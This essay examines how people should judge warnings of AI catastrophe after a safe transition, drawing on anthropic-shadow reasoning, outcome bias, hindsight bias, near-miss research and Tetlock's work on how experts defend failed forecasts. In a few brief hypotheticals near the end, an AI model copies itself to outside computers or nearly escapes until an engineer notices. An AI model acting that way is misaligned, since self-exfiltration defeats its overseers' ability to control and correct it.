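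The last step extends Jill's conclusion to Jack. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But the two can share every fact about the eruptions, the value of Q and each other's existence. Jack then knows only one thing that Jill does not, which is "I am Jack". Someone who knew only the shared facts would be equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever P is. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no information about volcanoes, and he should believe what Jill believes about them.

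### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas sums up his position in three claims:

- (A) Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- (B) Given that life has survived, the recorded frequency is evidence of a true rate higher than the recorded one.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a true rate close to the recorded one.

Numbers from the 2010 model illustrate this. Suppose that a planet has survived eleven periods, with one eruption in that time, and that nine in ten eruptions are fatal. One hypothesis is that the planet is violent, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, and the other is that it is quiet, with a 1 in 11 chance.

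| Evidence | Probability if violent | Probability if quiet | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven periods (A) | 0.14% | 39% | Quiet, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption on record, given survival (B) | 39% | 10% | Violent, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together (C) | 0.054% | 3.9% | Quiet, by 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow. Among planets where life survived, a single eruption in eleven periods is what we would expect from a violent planet. Someone who looked only at this row would go from even odds to 80% confidence that the planet is violent. But life survives that long on very few violent planets, so the first row outweighs the second. Someone who ignored survival and treated the record as eleven coin flips with one head would get the same combined ratio of 72 to 1.

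Thomas thinks the earlier writers noticed (B) and overlooked (A). He compares this to base-rate neglect, as when someone trusts a medical test without asking how common the disease is. The 5.5 in the 2010 paper is correct for the records survivors would find if the true chance were known to be 1 in 2. But survivors know the record and want to estimate the chance from it.

If every eruption is fatal, survivors can only have a record without eruptions, but Thomas thinks that record is still informative. A coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row probably has a very small chance of heads. Estimating the chance of an eruption as exactly zero would probably be too low, but so would the same estimate for the coin landing heads.

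Thomas makes the same objection to a 2019 estimate of human extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is roughly a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. The three researchers worried that this evidence might mislead, because a species may need a very long time before any of its members can study its past. Thomas replies that people discovered this need for a long time. He argues that the discovery and their existence together imply a long safe past, which is perfectly good evidence of low risk.

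### Which observer one might have been

Toby Crisford reached much the same conclusion earlier. He imagined a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. On average, people under a blue sky will have fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But a blue sky is also evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel exactly, so people can ignore the sky's colour when they estimate the rate. Anyone who believes in the anthropic shadow therefore has to explain why catastrophes that kill observers should be treated differently from catastrophes that turn the sky green.

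Crisford used Russian roulette to test the idea that people should never be surprised to exist, and so learn nothing from surviving, because they could not have observed the alternative. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. If she learns nothing from surviving, she has no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because she must use the dangerous gun once. A reader who had defended the idea that survivors learn nothing largely accepted this argument but remained uncomfortable treating non-existence as something one could have observed.

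The roulette case resembles the AI transition more closely than Jack's case does. Jack would never have been born if an earlier eruption had been fatal, but many of the people who survive an AI transition will have been alive before it. They can write down their probabilities in advance and decide how they will revise them if they survive.

The other possible explanation depends on how people should reason about which observer they are. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, she should treat her existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. The choice between them can matter a great deal. Suppose that a world contains either 10 people or 100, with even odds. On the self-sampling assumption, learning that she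 is one particular person favours the small world by 10 to 1. The doomsday argument is that, by the same reasoning, people who find themselves early in history should expect it to be short. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of this argument and concludes that the annual risk of a global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. At 0.2% a year, the risk over a century would be about 18%.

Readers of Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post that introduced Thomas's paper, tried to work out whether his reply depends on one of these assumptions. Scott Alexander asked whether it was the self-indication assumption under another name. A commenter called trammell answered with a small example, in which the annual risk of a fatal supervolcano is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and the first year passes safely. Ordinary use of Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the higher risk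 from 50% to 36%. Lukas Finnveden then added a second planet. The results were:

| Case | Self-sampling | Self-indication | Full anthropic shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet, two years at most | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| One planet, three years at most | 40% | 36% | 50% |
| Two planets, two years at most | 39% | 36% | 50% |

Under both assumptions, survivors can learn from the safe year. The results differ slightly because of the doomsday argument, which makes self-sampling somewhat more pessimistic from the start. To keep the probability at 50%, a person would have to compare herself only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Finnveden called this "kind of a wild reference class", and trammell knew of nobody who had argued for it. Alexander was more tolerant because odd reference classes seemed to him unavoidable in anthropics.

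The objection to the full shadow therefore looks strong, although Thomas expects controversy over his claim that the number of observers does not affect ordinary reasoning about chances. Survivors of the AI transition may then count a safe outcome as ordinary evidence, even if it is weak. Some AI catastrophes would also not be hidden, because people might survive an AI takeover and describe it.

### The anti-preparedness paradox

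In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), Grace Kind draws a different lesson from the fact that only survivors can judge their past policies. She imagines two civilisations, one that spends heavily on detecting and deflecting asteroids and one that spends nothing. The first deflects the occasional asteroid and judges its policy a success. If no asteroid has hit the second, it also judges its policy a success, and if one has, nobody is left to judge. So neglect may look more successful to survivors than it is, and Kind concludes that people should be highly sceptical of neglectful strategies.

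Suppose that 1,000 civilisations like B each have a 10% chance of being hit in a given century. About 900 would survive, and a survey of them would find unanimous approval of their policy, even though about one in ten of the civilisations that followed it were destroyed. Taking that survey as evidence for the policy would repeat David's mistake with the centenarians.

A single surviving civilisation faces a different problem. If Thomas is right, B's survival is evidence that asteroids are rare, and B goes wrong only if it treats one safe century as strong evidence. A has seen asteroids coming and knows roughly how many would have hit without its defences, so it can estimate the risk it would have faced without them. Because B has never looked for asteroids, it can't tell whether none came near or one narrowly missed. A civilisation that takes no precautions against AI could end up equally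 ignorant if the work it skipped included the testing that would have shown how dangerous its systems were.

### The argument from failed apocalypses

Survival also supports a popular argument that people have wrongly predicted the end of civilisation for a century, so they will be wrong about AI too. Ben Landau-Taylor reviews these predictions in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), starting after the First World War, when many thinkers expected new weapons to destroy civilisation in the next war. Later fears included worldwide radioactive fallout, famine from overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocking the sun) and a planet too hot to live on. In his account, intellectuals first show that something could destroy the world if it went far enough. Activists, journalists and novelists then drop the caveats, and the public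 loses interest after twenty or thirty years.

Landau-Taylor makes a more careful version of the argument. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology's destructive power grows over time. He objects that people who make predictions about AI conclude that something is "happening soon" because it is "possible in principle".

If Thomas is right, the failures on such a list are ordinary evidence and lower the odds, but not by much. If the seven fears above count as seven safe trials of a single process, Laplace's rule gives about an 11% chance that the eighth comes true, and the version that starts from 10% gives about 6%. Either risk is too high to justify building an AI merely because the first seven fears did not come true.

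If Thomas is wrong and survivors can learn nothing from surviving, predictions of total extinction would have to come off the list, because nobody could have compiled a list on which one had come true. But most of the entries would stay. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), for example, popularised the idea that mass starvation would bring collapse within the 1970s, and many people would have survived that collapse. In the 2010 model, if humanity survives a disaster nine times in ten and P is again 0.5, the factor is only about 1.06, compared with 5.5 when it survives one time in ten. So even a firm believer in the anthropic shadow should count these failures against the people who made the predictions.

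The seven fears may not be trials of the same thing. The fallout and nuclear-winter predictions were about what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Palladium does have better evidence against the second prediction than the fact that nuclear winter hasn't happened. Smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere much faster than the models implied. The warming prediction covers a period that hasn't ended. Landau-Taylor himself reports that most wealthy countries required cleaner industry during the 1970s, so the pollution fear looks much more like a case of effective precaution than a false alarm, and it is a poor reason for doing without precautions against AI.

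Adding ancient prophecies to the list would not help. The journalist Sean Thomas points out in *Where will AI strike first?* (2026) that for thousands of years nothing people did could have destroyed humanity. The failure of those prophecies shows how readily people expect the end, but it provides very little evidence about what happens once they can cause it.

AI belongs on Landau-Taylor's list if the class is technologies that the public came to fear would end civilisation, but the list has no earlier example of machines that might outthink people and pursue their own aims. That class is useful to somebody who knows only that many people are alarmed, since public alarm has been a bad guide. It is much less useful to somebody who has examined how the systems work, just as a driver who has seen ice on the road should not be reassured that the last seven warnings were wrong.

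## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

By Bayes' rule, a safe transition should usually change an onlooker's opinion of the earlier warnings only a little. But in psychology experiments, people who judge a decision when they already know its result are usually swayed by the result more than they should be.

### Surgery with an 8% risk of death

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds. A second case is identical except that the man dies. In other versions, the patient makes the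 decision or has a liver complaint.

The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The instructions reminded them to evaluate the thinking that went into the decision. These were the average ratings for the seven matched pairs:

| Decision | Who decided | After success | After failure |
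|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Choosing one of two equally good tests, which then indicated disease A | Physician | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| The same choice, but the test indicated disease B | Physician | −0.22 | −1.35 |
| Ordering a test too inaccurate to affect treatment | Physician | 1.15 | 1.20 |

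On average, students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. This difference probably understates the effect, because each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not let it count, but all four had rated successes higher than failures, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

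Students might still have suspected that the physician knew something the case left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, using gambles in which there was nothing more to know. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and at −6.5 if he lost. Across four such pairs of cases, ratings were about 10 points higher after a win than after a loss.

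Sometimes the man took the sure $200 and then learned how the gamble would have ended. Students rated his choice 15.1 if he would have won nothing and 9.3 if he would have won the $300. So a cautious choice looks wiser once people learn that the risky one would have gone badly. People who pay for precautions against AI may not get that credit, because after a safe transition nobody can tell the public what would have happened without the precautions.

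People don't always undervalue caution, though. In a third experiment a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy people. A positive result would therefore raise the chance of cancer to only

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%,

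so the X-ray can't affect the treatment, and it has costs and dangers of its own. Students nevertheless gave the physician who ordered it 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. They gave the physician who rightly skipped it −1.0 and −9.3. The outcome affected both ratings, but the students' liking for a useless precaution affected them more.

### From the decision to the person

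How people rate a decision matters partly because it affects whom they trust next time. Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to predict a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. A good outcome added 3.4 points, even after they excluded predictions from anyone who thought the outcome should count. The instructions said that other hospital staff performed the operation, so a death during surgery did not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Some students who defended using the outcome treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

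The last experiment, with 111 students, compared the influence of the outcome with that of the decision's quality. Each student imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card nothing. The ordinary deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, while the proportion in the mystery deck was unknown. In one version the classmate draws from the mystery deck, wins, switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. In another the classmate loses with the mystery deck, switches and loses again.

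The losing classmate made the better decision. If every proportion of red cards was equally likely at the start, then by Laplace's rule the chance of another red card from the mystery deck is about 2/3 after a red one and 1/3 after a black one. The winner's choice therefore lowered the chance of a red card from 2/3 to 1/2, while the loser's raised it from 1/3 to 1/2. The students nevertheless preferred the winner. After the wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. In each version, roughly half did not change their minds.

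Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn a sensible rule, that bad outcomes tend to come from bad decisions, and then apply it where it doesn't hold. They also suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. They found some evidence for this when the physician made the decision, but not when the patient did, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### A larger replication

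Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, then repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Before giving a rating, everyone had to correctly state the percentage of patients who die from the operation.

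The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The patient's decision scored 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. The physician's d was 1.10 and the patient's was 0.77. If the ratings followed bell curves, a d of 1.10 would mean that a random reader of the success story rated the decision higher than a random reader of the failure story about 78% of the time.

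Unlike the students of 1988, these people generally thought the outcome should count. When Aiyer and colleagues asked them, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The effect size was d = 0.64, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

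So most of those who judged the decision by its outcome were consistent with the principle they stated. They stated it after rating the decision, and some may have been defending the rating they had just given. But if their answers are sincere, reminding the public after a safe transition that good outcomes can follow bad decisions won't be enough, because many people will openly maintain that results are what matter.

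Neither experiment included people who rated the decision without learning its outcome, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from approval of success and how much from disapproval of failure. Only approval of success could affect how people judge a safe transition. One result suggests that people give credit for success itself. On a seven-point scale, they held the decider more responsible after a success (6.01) than after a failure (5.51). AI companies might likewise get much of the credit for a safe transition, whether or not their decisions had much to do with it.

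### Hindsight bias

Everyone in the surgery experiments knew that the risk was 8%. After an AI transition, people will have no agreed figure, so they will have to work out how large the risk looked beforehand when they already know the outcome.

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether knowing an outcome changes how likely people think it was, in experiments that Baron and Hershey summarise. His subjects read a scenario and gave probabilities for several ways it could have ended. Some first learned which ending had supposedly occurred. They then had to estimate what probability they would have given it without knowing, or what probability other people who did not know would have given it. In both cases, they gave the ending higher probabilities than people who did not know it. The ending they had learned also affected which details of the scenario they considered relevant.

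Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with learning from the outcome. A forecaster who lowers her probability that alignment was hard from 30% to about 4% after a safe transition is learning. She would show hindsight bias if she concluded that 4% had been the sensible estimate beforehand and that anyone who had said 30% was panicking.

After a safe AI transition, hindsight bias and outcome bias would both make risky decisions look better. Suppose a company released a system when the best available estimate of the risk was 28%. A judge who now thinks, because of hindsight bias, that the risk had looked more like 10% will find the release less reckless. Outcome bias will then improve the judge's opinion of the release further because it turned out well. The judge will also think less of those who argued against it, both because their fears seem exaggerated and because their advice would have delayed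 something that succeeded.

Written records made at the time of a decision may reduce hindsight bias. In a visual exercise that Wu, Shimojo and colleagues ran in 2012, the bias was smaller when judges could see a record of how the decider had reached the decision.

### The auditor who finds nothing

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and regulators want them to be sceptical. When something looks wrong, a good auditor investigates. This takes time and annoys the client, and the explanation often turns out to be innocent.

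*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019) tested how supervisors treat an auditor in this position. The subjects were 89 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, from two of the eight largest international accounting firms. All had evaluated staff before, on average eight times. They read about Sam, a junior who notices evidence that does not fit the reported revenue of a company's sporting-goods division. Sam makes inquiries, gathers more evidence and goes well over budget. The inconsistency turns out to come from work the division had moved overseas. In one version the accounts are correct, while in the other the overseas operation has been recording revenue too early and Sam has found a significant misstatement.

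The seniors rated Sam's overall performance on a scale from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to +5 (above expectations). Sam averaged 3.26 after finding a misstatement and 1.65 after finding none, although the warning signs and the response to them were the same. Brazel and colleagues describe this as penalising sceptical staff, but both averages were above 0, so Sam was praised less rather than condemned.

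They also tried to reduce the gap. Half the seniors saw a budget file with a note explaining why the extra work had been necessary. When Sam found nothing, the note made them more likely to regard the overspending as a normal cost of an audit rather than as lost time. But it had almost no effect on Sam's rating. The test was imperfect because 17 of the 89 later misremembered whether they had seen an explanation, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

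An earlier experiment, from 2016, produced nearly the same averages, 1.69 and 3.18, with seniors from one firm. Two other remedies had little effect in that experiment: having Sam consult the supervisor about the problem, and having the client's audit committee strongly support the auditors.

The audit studies come closest of these experiments to the judgement people will have to make about those who warned of AI catastrophe. The surgeon and the gambler took risks, whereas Sam spent other people's time and money checking for one. Sam had good reasons to check, but the spending was obvious and the feared problem was not there. The judges were also professionals doing a familiar task, and the check had hurt their own team's budget. An AI researcher who persuades a company to delay a release for three months of testing, and then finds nothing wrong, is in much the same position as Sam.

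The audit experiments differ from an AI transition in two important ways. Unlike Sam's investigation, which established whether the accounts were wrong, a safe transition doesn't establish whether AI was dangerous. The experiments also did not test the preparedness paradox, because Sam's investigation could not remove a misstatement before anyone saw it, as a precaution against AI might remove a danger.

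It is also arguable whether the whole gap is bias. The seniors were rating overall performance, and an auditor who finds a misstatement has given the firm something valuable. A supervisor could reasonably reward that without thinking the decision to investigate any wiser. But junior staff who notice the pattern will respond to it in either case. Suppose that one warning sign in five conceals a real misstatement. A junior who investigates them all can expect an average rating of

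0.2 × 3.26 + 0.8 × 1.65 ≈ 1.97.

If someone who ignores the warning signs and stays within budget is usually rated 2.5, ignoring the signs is better for their career until a misstatement comes to light. The incentive to ignore them grows as the danger becomes rarer.

### Near misses that people count as successes

If people judged decisions only by how things ended, they should rate a near miss the same as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* by asking students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Managers with near misses got about the same ratings as managers with successes, and both groups' ratings differed significantly from those of managers who had failed. This pattern appeared among both the students and the NASA participants.

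In further experiments, people made risky choices themselves. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on past failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the group had learned from the near misses that failure was less likely, as Bayes' rule might allow, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

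A near miss can be strong evidence of danger. Suppose that on ice, the woman driving home in January slides across the centre line half the time, and that each slide has a 40% chance of meeting oncoming traffic. Her risk of a crash is then 1 in 5, as assumed earlier. If she slides only once in 4,000 drives on a wet road, with the same 40% chance of oncoming traffic, her risk is the 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier.

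| What happened | Probability on ice | Probability on a wet road | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slide | 50% | 99.975% | Wet road, by 2 to 1 |
| Slide, nothing coming | 30% | 0.015% | Ice, by 2,000 to 1 |
| Crash | 20% | 0.01% | Ice, by 2,000 to 1 |

If she remembers only that she got home, she has weak evidence for a wet road, about 1.25 to 1, but remembering the slide gives her overwhelming evidence of ice. In this example, the near miss is exactly as strong evidence of ice as a crash would be, because only oncoming traffic determines whether a slide becomes a crash. Someone who records the drive only as a success loses nearly all of this evidence.

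Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about a cruise, an oil rig and a household facing a hurricane. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" near misses, because the escape seems to show that the system can cope. She calls a near miss "vulnerable" when its description emphasises how close it came to causing harm, and people were more likely to take precautions after reading this kind of description. The same event can often support either description. If a random arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner can conclude that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it.

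Expertise doesn't seem to help much. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane. Researchers differ on why. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous an event feels, but not how likely people think it is. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, in which people focus on the vivid details of one case and overlook how often failures happen in general.

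Behaviour in real disasters is less consistent. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, in which residents who had suffered little damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too. But when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996, after people there had evacuated, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in residents' decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. So AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for safety professionals, overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. One false alarm did not destroy trust in hurricane warnings, perhaps because residents already knew that hurricanes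 were real. People who have never seen an AI catastrophe may lose trust in warnings more easily.

Organisations can get better at noticing near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's significance. Peter Madsen, who co-wrote the study, said that people "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened".

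Catherine Tinsley writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which an organisation could have learned. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it is little help in estimating how often they lead to disaster, because looking back from disasters leaves out all the near misses that weren't followed by one.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes correct. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decider knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. In their experiments, the judge knew everything relevant that the decider had known, so the outcome gave no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Outside the laboratory, the decider usually knew more than the judge does, so the outcome can be evidence. If all we know about a space shuttle launch is that the shuttle exploded, we can reasonably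 suspect that somebody made a bad decision.

Most people will be in this position after an AI transition, because companies know a good deal about their systems that outsiders don't. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company's private tests had put the risk of a release at 2% or at 40%. A safe release favours the lower figure by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1, so the outsider should become 62% confident that the company had good grounds for it. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 20 to 1. A safe release therefore justifies thinking only slightly better of the company, while a disaster would justify thinking much worse of it. Outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to misrepresent what they knew, as a company defending its record would.

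People can also learn from an outcome about the next decision of the same kind. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to expect more red cards, while drawing one from the ordinary deck is not. Likewise, if forecasts of an AI catastrophe mostly reflected ignorance, a safe transition is a reason to worry less about another of the same kind, but not to think better of whoever took the first gamble.

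A judge can learn whether a company had good grounds by reading its test results and internal warnings from before the release, rather than guessing from the outcome. But Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The outcome also affected the ratings of Sam's supervisors even though they had the reasons in front of them, and a thorough inquiry would face the same problem. Experimenters can avoid it by using judges who don't know the outcome. After an AI transition there won't be any such judges, so people who want a verdict unaffected by the outcome will have to write it down beforehand.

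## How experts defend forecasts that did not come true

Unlike the people in those experiments, who judged somebody else's decision, many of those judging a safe transition will be judging their own public forecasts. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Philip Tetlock studied how specialists in history and world politics respond to "close calls", claims that something nearly happened. They tended to reject close calls that threatened a theory they held and to welcome ones that excused a forecast they had got wrong.

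### "I was not almost wrong"

Some scholars believe that whenever one state threatens to become too powerful, other states combine against it and restore the balance. If that is a law of politics, Hitler was always going to lose. Tetlock measured how strongly experts held theories like this, then presented them with ways history might have gone differently. One was that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept concentrating the Luftwaffe's attacks on airbases and radar stations. Another was that the Soviet Union would have collapsed if the German army had made better use of local resentment of Stalin's rule.

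An expert can dispute the claim about Göring by arguing that Göring would never have kept attacking the airbases, that doing so would not have won the battle, or that a German victory there would not have made much difference in the end. Experts who were committed to a theory used all three replies more than other experts did. They used the third most often and the first least often, perhaps because it is easy to imagine a commander giving a different order but impossible to check what Europe would have looked like five years later.

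Tetlock did not treat this as proof of bias. An expert may believe in the balance of power because he has studied such what-ifs and found them implausible. But the experts who resisted the what-ifs most also tended to score high on "need for closure", a preference for quick, simple explanations and a reluctance to reopen them. This suggests that both temperament and evidence affected their answers.

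### "I was almost right"

Tetlock also collected forecasts and went back to the experts once the results were known. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or grow harsher. He asked all the experts to rate, on a nine-point scale, how sound their reading of the basic forces had been. Depending on the subject, average ratings ranged from 6.5 to 7.6 among experts whose forecasts had come true and from 6.3 to 7.1 among those whose forecasts had failed.

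The experts who were wrong remained almost as confident in their understanding as those who were right. Many said they had nearly been right. They argued that the 1991 coup by Soviet hardliners had almost succeeded, and that South Africa could easily have turned out differently without exceptional leaders in F.W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

A close call can be a fair excuse, but usually only a partial one. Suppose that before 1991 an observer was undecided between two theories of Soviet politics, with these invented probabilities:

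| Outcome | Hardline theory | Reform theory |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian rule returns | 80% | 30% |
| Hardliners attempt a coup and fail | 15% | 20% |
| Reform continues without a coup | 5% | 50% |

If he learns only that authoritarian rule did not return, his confidence in the hardline theory should fall from 50% to 22%. If he also learns about the failed coup, his confidence should still fall, but only to 43%, because a failed coup was nearly as likely under the hardline theory as under the reform theory.

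In a second paper, in 1999, Tetlock listed five ways in which experts defended failed forecasts. All five could easily reappear after a safe AI transition, among people who had predicted a catastrophe:

| Defence | An example from politics | After a safe AI transition |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never held | Real shock therapy would have prevented the inflation, but nobody tried it | "I said it would kill us if companies kept using the old methods, and they changed them" |
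| Something unforeseen intervened | Privatisation would have brought growth, but the government mismanaged the currency | "A chip shortage slowed the race just in time" |
| It almost happened | The 1991 coup nearly succeeded | "One engineer happened to notice, or that model would have escaped" |
| It will still happen | Hardline communists may yet win in Moscow | "The next generation of systems is the dangerous one" |
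| Forecasting is hard | Politics is unpredictable, so one miss means little | "Nobody could have predicted this, but my account of the danger is still correct" |

Any of these defences might be true. The first could describe effective precaution and the third luck, while the fourth is Scott Alexander's argument about the rising dose. Tetlock also warned against dismissing the defences as excuses. But he found that experts who had been more confident used more of them, and that experts who strongly defended a failed forecast tended not to lower their confidence afterwards, while those who defended it less did.

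People who had dismissed the danger would be tempted by the other kind of defence. Suppose the records show that a model had begun copying itself to outside computers and that an engineer noticed by chance. A sceptic could say that somebody was bound to notice, that the copies would not have worked, or that a few copies could never have led to a catastrophe. A company that credits its own safeguards will not want to hear either that they nearly failed or that nothing would have happened without them.

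### Imagining other endings to the Cuban missile crisis

Since experts resist close-call claims that threaten their theories, making them think about how events could have gone differently might help. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow tried this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked experts to estimate, for each day of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, how likely the crisis then was to end peacefully or violently.

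Some of the experts first considered specific events that might have changed the ending, and they thought a violent ending had remained possible for longer than experts who skipped this exercise did. Another 34 had to produce the alternatives themselves. They divided the violent endings into those that stayed local and those that spread beyond the Caribbean, then divided each of these by whether more or fewer than 100 people died, and finally divided the deadlier ones into conventional and nuclear conflicts. Afterwards they too were less sure that the crisis had been bound to end peacefully. Experts with a low need for closure changed their estimates considerably more than those with a high one.

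Working through alternative outcomes one by one can make people's probabilities contradict each other, even though it looks like a cure for hindsight bias. Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance of peace on a certain day and a 10% chance of violence. She then works through six violent endings and gives each 4%. These add up to 24%, so her probabilities for that day now total 114%.

One cause is that a question about "violence" in general brings few concrete possibilities to mind, so people may underestimate the total. Another is that a specific ending comes with a story, and people find detailed stories more believable than they should. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the superpowers than to a break in relations for any reason. The first can't be more probable,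 because it is only one way the second could happen. The contradiction in the Cuban estimates shows that at least one number is wrong, but it doesn't show whether 10% was too low or 24% was too high.

Open-minded experts were especially prone to this problem. Experts with a high need for closure gave more consistent answers, partly because they were unwilling to take far-fetched scenarios seriously. People who never imagine other outcomes will therefore tend to see history as inevitable, but imagining a great many may lead someone to see almost any outcome as a narrow escape.

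An inquiry into a safe AI transition could underestimate or overestimate the risk. If it never asks how things might have gone wrong, it will probably find that the risk was low. If it commissions forty detailed disaster scenarios and gives each a 2% chance, it will conclude that the world had an 80% chance of disaster and was very lucky. It would do better to estimate the total risk separately, then revise that estimate and the scenario probabilities until they agree. It should also describe the ways a disaster could have been averted in as much detail as the disasters, since describing an outcome in detail tends to make it seem more likely.

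### Forecasts that leave less room for excuses

A forecaster can rule out some of these defences in advance. Giving a date makes it harder to say that the event will still happen, and giving a probability makes clear how much one miss should count. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that differ a good deal in how precise they are. Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The verdict was "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. This forecast was clear enough to be judged simply false.

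A pair of forecasts can be more informative than one. *Hurtling through 2026* covers five kinds of task, including video games and mathematics. For each kind, it lists an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Managing all ten would suggest that the probabilities were too low, and managing none would suggest that they were too high.

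The grading needs rules as well. According to the State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), each of the report's yearly predictions has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the publishers never edit the wording afterwards. They counted two of their ten 2025 forecasts as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The success rate is therefore 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The publishers grade their own forecasts, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

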